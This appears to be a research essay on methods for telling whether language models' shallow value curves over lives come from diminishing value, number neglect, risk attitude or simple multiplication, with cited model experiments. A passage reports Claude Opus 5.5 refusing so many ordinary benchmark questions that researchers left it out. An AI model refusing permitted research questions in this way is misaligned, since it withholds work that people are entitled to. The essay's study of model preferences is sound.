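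The experiment wasn't designed to separate favoritism from sensitivity to numbers, because the preferred outcome could differ from the less preferred one in who was saved, how many were saved, or both. Neither difference appeared to affect the quality of the work, so the models gave no sign of working harder for the groups they favored on the questionnaire. Nor did they seem to work harder to save more people, which would be disappointing in an agent meant to care about lives.

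This is good evidence against the idea that the fitted utilities act as goals that models pursue whenever they can. It is weaker evidence about advice, because a model that recommends where to send aid can favor a group without any extra effort, just by choosing it. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

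## Tests that separate diminishing value from neglect of numbers

A model's fitted value curve over lives can be shallow because the model values each additional life less, because it barely takes the numbers into account, or because of how researchers scored its choices. The scores look the same in each case, so researchers have to ask the model other questions whose expected answers depend on the explanation.

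Two hypothetical choosers illustrate the predictions. A linear valuer values saving N people in proportion to N, and a log valuer values it at ln(1 + N). The log curve is hard to defend for lives because it gives the first life saved hundreds of times as much value as the thousandth.

### Matching a certain rescue with a gamble

Suppose a rescuer can save 100 people for certain, or try a plan that has a chance p of saving 1,000 and otherwise saves nobody. A researcher varies p until the model is equally likely to choose either plan. If the model maximizes expected utility, then at that point:

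p · v(1,000) = v(100)

A linear valuer switches at a chance of 0.10 and a log valuer at about 0.67. A model that bases its valuation on a typical victim and ignores the number of victims would switch only at a chance close to 1.

This test doesn't treat consistency as a measure of value. A Thurstonian model assigns a logarithmic curve to the chooser with linear values and proportional noise, but that chooser still switches at 0.10 because its errors there favor each plan equally often. If an AI model with a logarithmic fitted curve switches near 0.10, the scoring method probably produced the curve. If it switches near 0.67, the scoring method didn't produce the curve, but the AI model could either value later lives less or have a compressed impression of 1,000.

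The form of the question can distort the result. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports that four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, tended to choose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one, in an experiment with 25,920 calls. Its opening example compares a sales lead that has an 80% chance of bringing in $300 with one that has a 20% chance of bringing in $1,400. The post treats them as equal on average, but they are worth $240 and $280, so the higher price for the riskier lead is reasonable. Still, a model asked how many lives saved for certain would be worth as much as a gamble may give a different answer from the one its choices imply.

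### Why a gamble doesn't measure value alone

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak describes two people who would both rather have $50 than a coin toss for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he doesn't want to risk ending up with nothing. Expected utility theory gives both a concave utility curve, although money has diminishing value only for Alice.

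Some philosophers reply that utility is whatever quantity makes the theory fit a person's choices, so it needn't match how much Bob wants the money. Buchak answers that the theory can still fail to fit Bob's other choices, and she gives Rabin's argument about small bets as one example. This definition of utility also helps little with choices about lives, because the aim there is to find out how much the chooser values each person.

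*Marginal Value and Intrinsic Risk Aversion* (1988) considers someone who finds $1,500 exactly as good as a coin toss for $5,000 or nothing. They give up $1,000 of the average payout, partly because the first $2,500 may matter more to them than the second, and partly because gambling may make them nervous. Their answer alone can't show how much each reason contributes. *Relative Risk Aversion* proposes measuring strength of preference separately and comparing it with the utility curve inferred from gambles. *The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference* measured both among 253 farmers over two years and found them distinct.

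*AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) studied 50 models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk-averse. After such training, a model could therefore require a higher chance of saving 1,000 people without valuing any of them less. A linear valuer that treated every probability p as p^5.7 would switch at 0.67, just like the log valuer. That is an extreme preference for certainty, but a model trained to avoid any chance of disaster might have it.

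A model's preference against gambling can be slight. Most of the models that Marks and Vollberg tested usually chose the option with the higher average payout, but gambled only 11% to 38% of the time when the averages were equal. A preference that only breaks ties would barely change the point at which a model switches between declining and accepting a gamble.

The equation may not apply to some models. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites tests by Tak and colleagues in which models widely violated the axioms of expected utility theory, though they did much better with more reasoning. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) adds that conventional evaluations cannot distinguish a model that misreads a risk from one that prefers to be cautious or bold.

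### Adding people who are safe either way

One way to separate diminishing value from a taste for certainty is to change how many other people are safe. The researcher first finds the model's certainty equivalent for a 50% chance of saving 1,000 people, then repeats the question after adding that B other people will survive whatever the rescuer does. For the log valuer, the certainty equivalent is:

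√((1 + B)(1,001 + B)) − (1 + B)

The table compares the log valuer with a linear valuer and with a version of Bob who values lives linearly but treats a 50% chance as if it were 40%.

| Others safe either way | Log valuer | Linear valuer | Linear valuer who likes certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 500 | 400 |
| 100 | 232 | 500 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 414 | 500 | 400 |
| 10,000 | 488 | 500 | 400 |

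The log valuer becomes almost risk-neutral because its curve is nearly straight between 10,000 and 11,000. A preference for certainty has the same effect however many people are already safe, because it depends on the probabilities.

The answer of a model with compressed perception depends on the wording. If the options mention only the people at stake, the model still compares 1,000 with some smaller number, and its answer stays near 31. If the options give totals, such as "10,000 or 11,000 survivors", the two numbers seem almost equally large and its answer rises to about 488. A researcher should try both wordings, because a model that values the total number of survivors logarithmically answers 488 under both.

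A defender of the logarithmic curve could start a new curve for each rescue, so that the 10,000 others make no difference, but would then have to decide again how to group rescues. An exponential curve, on which each further life is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, also leaves the certainty equivalent unchanged. But an exponential curve that gives an answer of 400 makes each life count less than a three-thousandth as much once 10,000 others are safe. A researcher could check for this drop by asking the model to compare saving the 1,000 people with preventing a fixed number of injuries, with and without the 10,000 others.

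*Separating marginal utility and probabilistic risk aversion* (Wakker, 1994) describes another solution, which compares differences in utility without depending on how the chooser treats probabilities. A version for lives could use two plans that each depend on a coin toss. Plan A saves 100 people on heads and 50 on tails. Plan B saves 10 on tails, and the researcher raises its number for heads until the chooser finds the two plans equally good. The researcher then replaces the 100 in plan A with that number and repeats the question.

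| Chooser | Number for heads in plan A | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear valuer | 100 | 140 | 180 |
| Linear valuer who likes certainty | 100 | 160 | 220 |
| Log valuer | 100 | 467 | 2,170 |

Each step compensates for the same loss on tails, so each adds the same amount of value. Steps of equal size therefore indicate linear value, regardless of the chooser's attitude to risk, and growing steps indicate a concave curve. Like the matching question, this procedure can't distinguish a concave value curve from compressed perception.

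### Asking about money, kayaks and wellbeing

A researcher can separate diminishing value from neglect of numbers by keeping the numbers the same and changing what they count. The matching question is then what chance of getting 1,000 units is as good as getting 100 units for certain.

| What the numbers count | A sensible valuer's answer | Log-compressed perception |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars, for someone with $50,000 and logarithmic utility | 0.101 | 0.67 |
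| Kayaks the owner can't sell or give away | close to 1 | 0.67 |
| Years in full health, one for each person | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Lives saved | 0.10 | 0.67 |

Real diminishing value depends on what is being counted, whereas compressed perception of numbers affects every row. The kayak row is especially informative because it also exposes a model that just multiplies the numbers. Such a model would answer 0.10, although 1,000 kayaks are hardly more useful to one person than 100.

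Models may also have different habits for different subjects. For example, a model may have learned from financial advice to be careful with investments, and its caution over dollars would look like diminishing value. Mikaelson and colleagues offered the same bare gambles in dollars and in tokens, with average payouts of 100 and 200. The unit made no clear difference for six of the eight models with usable results, but Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi K3 were more cautious with dollars. Compressed perception can't explain their caution because the numbers were the same, and diminishing utility could explain almost none of it at such small stakes. The word "dollars" probably changed how these two models approached the choice.

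The reverse test keeps the number of lives the same and changes how it is presented, so diminishing value can't explain any change in the answers. Yang and colleagues did this with text and images, but their analysis treated sacrificing two people to save four the same as sacrificing one to save two. It therefore measured sensitivity to the ratio of people saved to people sacrificed. A test of the value curve would need to vary the number saved without sacrificing anyone.

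### Showing the numbers separately and together

A researcher can ask a model to rate rescues of 10, 100 and 1,000 people in separate conversations, then ask for all three ratings together. If the model values each additional life less, the curve of ratings against people rescued should have the same shape both times. If it has only a vague impression of each number, the curve should be straighter when it can compare the numbers. Ratings of money straightened in this way in Marks and Vollberg's experiments, which did not include rescues. Marks and Vollberg suggest that future studies use ratings without an upper limit, which would suit large numbers of lives better.

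A straighter curve for rescues shown in a list could also come from a simple rule, such as one point per person. The test works poorly with gambles because even a single gamble puts two numbers side by side. Separate evaluation requires asking the model to rate or price one rescue at a time.

### Removing the limit on payment

A researcher can ask how much a government with a budget of $1 trillion should pay for a rescue, so that a limited budget doesn't hold down the payments for larger rescues. If the government values each life at $5 million and has logarithmic utility of money, it should pay 9.98 times as much to save 1,000 people as to save 100. A government that values lives saved by the logarithm of their number would still pay only about 1.5 times as much.

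Removing the budget limit could make a large difference for language models. Alexander and Kling found that in 69 comparisons, the amounts models advised households to pay never fell as income rose. Between incomes of $35,000 and $75,000, the two newest models' estimates rose at least in proportion to income. In the largest increase, the recommended payment became about five times as large when income slightly more than doubled. Studies of people usually find that income has a much weaker effect.

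The researcher can also ask for a price per person, but that question alone can hide neglect of numbers. A model that ignores the number of people will give the same price per person for 100 people as for 1,000, just as a linear valuer would. Asking for the total as well distinguishes the two, because the model that ignores the number will give nearly the same total for both groups. A log valuer's answers are consistent, since its price per person falls by 85% from 100 people to 1,000 whether the researcher asks for it directly or calculates it from the total.

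Even consistent answers could come from a rule of thumb. Alexander and Kling note that a model could pass their tests by recommending a fixed share of income, reduced for distance, or because its training data included the research on such surveys. For lives, a model might apply an official value per life and multiply it by the number of lives. The answers also depend on whether the model reasons first. When Alexander and Kling asked directly for the highest acceptable tax, reasoning multiplied Claude Haiku 4.5's answers by 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3.

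### When a model just calculates

A model that reads "a 50% chance of saving 1,000 people" can multiply the two numbers and compare 500 with the other options. It will then appear to value lives perfectly linearly. This may reflect equal concern for every person, but the arithmetic would be the same if the options involved teraflops or kayaks.

The best evidence that models do this comes from the benchmark by Mikaelson and colleagues at the research organization Rethink Priorities. In the basic task, a model chose between a sure 5 to 15 tokens and a coin toss that paid either 20 tokens or nothing. The researchers repeated each choice 50 times and estimated the certainty equivalent, the amount at which the model would take the sure option half the time. A risk-neutral model that gambles when offered 9 tokens but accepts 10, which equals the coin toss's expected value, gets a certainty equivalent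 of 9.5.

They gave this task to 15 OpenAI models from five generations. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The smaller models changed less steadily. The mini version rose from 7.23 in the GPT-4 generation to 10.02 in GPT-4.1, which is slightly risk-seeking. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of risk neutrality.

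Earlier GPT models came closer to risk-neutral when they were shown all the sure amounts together or explained their reasoning before answering. Both conditions make it easier to calculate an average payout. Mikaelson and colleagues also compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families. The newer model chose the option with the higher average payout more often in every family except GLM.

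The older models could usually do the arithmetic too. When they chose the lower average, most had still worked out the gamble's expected value, and they rarely got it wrong. The story around the numbers swayed them more often. Among GPT-4o's answers that followed the higher average, 35% ignored the story entirely, compared with 93% for GPT-5.6. These figures rely on the models' own written explanations.

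Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of 13 realistic scenarios, while most other models stayed close to neutral in nearly all of them. Claude Sonnet 5 was close to neutral in most scenarios. Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. It refused one question about AI autonomy 89% of the time when the gamble was listed first and 1% of the time when the sure option was.

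In one comparison, Mikaelson and colleagues' figures show that Opus 5 was much less stable than the other three leading models, although they describe it as much more stable. Its answers had a spread of 0.312 tokens, while no other model's exceeded 0.034, and a larger spread means less stability. Its certainty equivalent also shifted by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or separately, while the other three models' didn't shift. A single certainty equivalent is therefore a poor summary of Opus 5.

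The researchers acknowledge that they didn't separate attitude to risk from the marginal utility of the goods. This matters in one scenario, where Opus 5 chose to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review rather than accept a coin toss between 80 and 10. It explained that it didn't value independent decisions for their own sake. If a model doesn't value more autonomy, turning down the gamble isn't evidence of risk aversion. Gemini 3.8 Flash was offered 34 decisions for certain, calculated that the gamble averaged 45, and took the gamble.

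None of the payoffs was a number of lives. In the closest scenario, a medical policymaker chooses between a treatment that gives patients 8.5 more years on average and one that gives half of them 15 years and the other half 2. With many patients, the second treatment is also almost certain to average 8.5 years. The choice is mainly about how to distribute years among patients, so it can't show how a model values saving more patients.

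The prompts for the test of rising dollar stakes also stated the gamble's expected value. Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick gave answers close to that value throughout, so they may have been repeating the number. When another part of the study offered Llama 4 Maverick a coin toss for $400 or nothing without stating the expected value, its certainty equivalent was only about $123. In similar gambles, Qwen3 8B took even the smallest sure amount offered. The tests differed in other ways, but a researcher testing how models value lives should leave the expected number of survivors out of the prompt.

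Questions where multiplying the most prominent numbers gives the wrong answer would also help. Suppose 200 people each need one dose of a drug to survive. A delivery of 100 doses saves 100 of them, but 1,000 doses saves only 200. A model that valued lives linearly would treat the smaller delivery as equal to a 50% chance of the larger one, while a model that multiplied doses would treat it as equal to a 10% chance. An answer of 50% would show that the model had kept track of the people, but couldn't prove that it cared about them.

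### Reading the answers together

The table gives each explanation's predictions for lives, except in the column on other goods. The second column gives the chance of saving 1,000 people that is as good as saving 100 for certain. The third gives the certainty equivalent of a 50% chance of saving 1,000, before and after 10,000 others are safe. The last compares the total a very rich government should pay to save 1,000 people with the total it should pay to save 100.

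| Explanation | Matching chance | Certainty equivalent | Other goods | Separate, then joint | Government payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear value, curved by scoring | 0.10 | 500, then 500 | Depends on the good | No change | 10 times |
| Value of ln(1 + N) | 0.67 | 31, then 488 | Depends on the good | No change | 1.5 times |
| Linear value with a taste for certainty | Above 0.10 | Below 500, no shift | Same caution about risk | No change | 10 times |
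| Log-compressed perception | 0.67 | 31, then 31, or 488 if the options give totals | Same curve for all | Straightens | 1.5 times |
| Limited budget | 0.10 | 500, then 500 | Flattens payments only | No change | 10 times |
| Multiplying the numbers | 0.10 | 500, then 500 | Straight for all, even kayaks | Straight if the numbers are clear | 10 times |

An invented model, M, shows how the tests work together. The curve fitted to M's values for lives is logarithmic and shallow. In separate conversations, M treats a 40% chance of saving 1,000 people as equal to saving 100 for certain, and a 50% chance of saving 1,000 as equal to saving 177 for certain. Neither the scoring method nor a limited budget can explain these answers, since the choices involve no payment.

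Two explanations fit both answers exactly. M could value saving N people at N^0.4, or it could value lives linearly and treat each probability p as p^2.5. The researcher then adds that 10,000 other people are safe. M's answer stays at 177 when the options mention only the people at stake, but rises to about 490 when they give totals that include the 10,000. Treating p as p^2.5 predicts 177 in both versions, and diminishing value over the total number of survivors predicts about 490 in both. Only compressed perception of the numbers predicts that the answer will change with the wording.

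M also gives a matching chance of 40% for dollars and for kayaks that nobody can sell, which supports the same diagnosis. When the researcher puts all the questions in one list, the chance falls to 11% for both lives and kayaks. Evidently, M's first answers came from a weak impression of the numbers and its later ones from multiplication. The researcher therefore has no evidence that M values the thousandth life less than the first, or that it values them equally.
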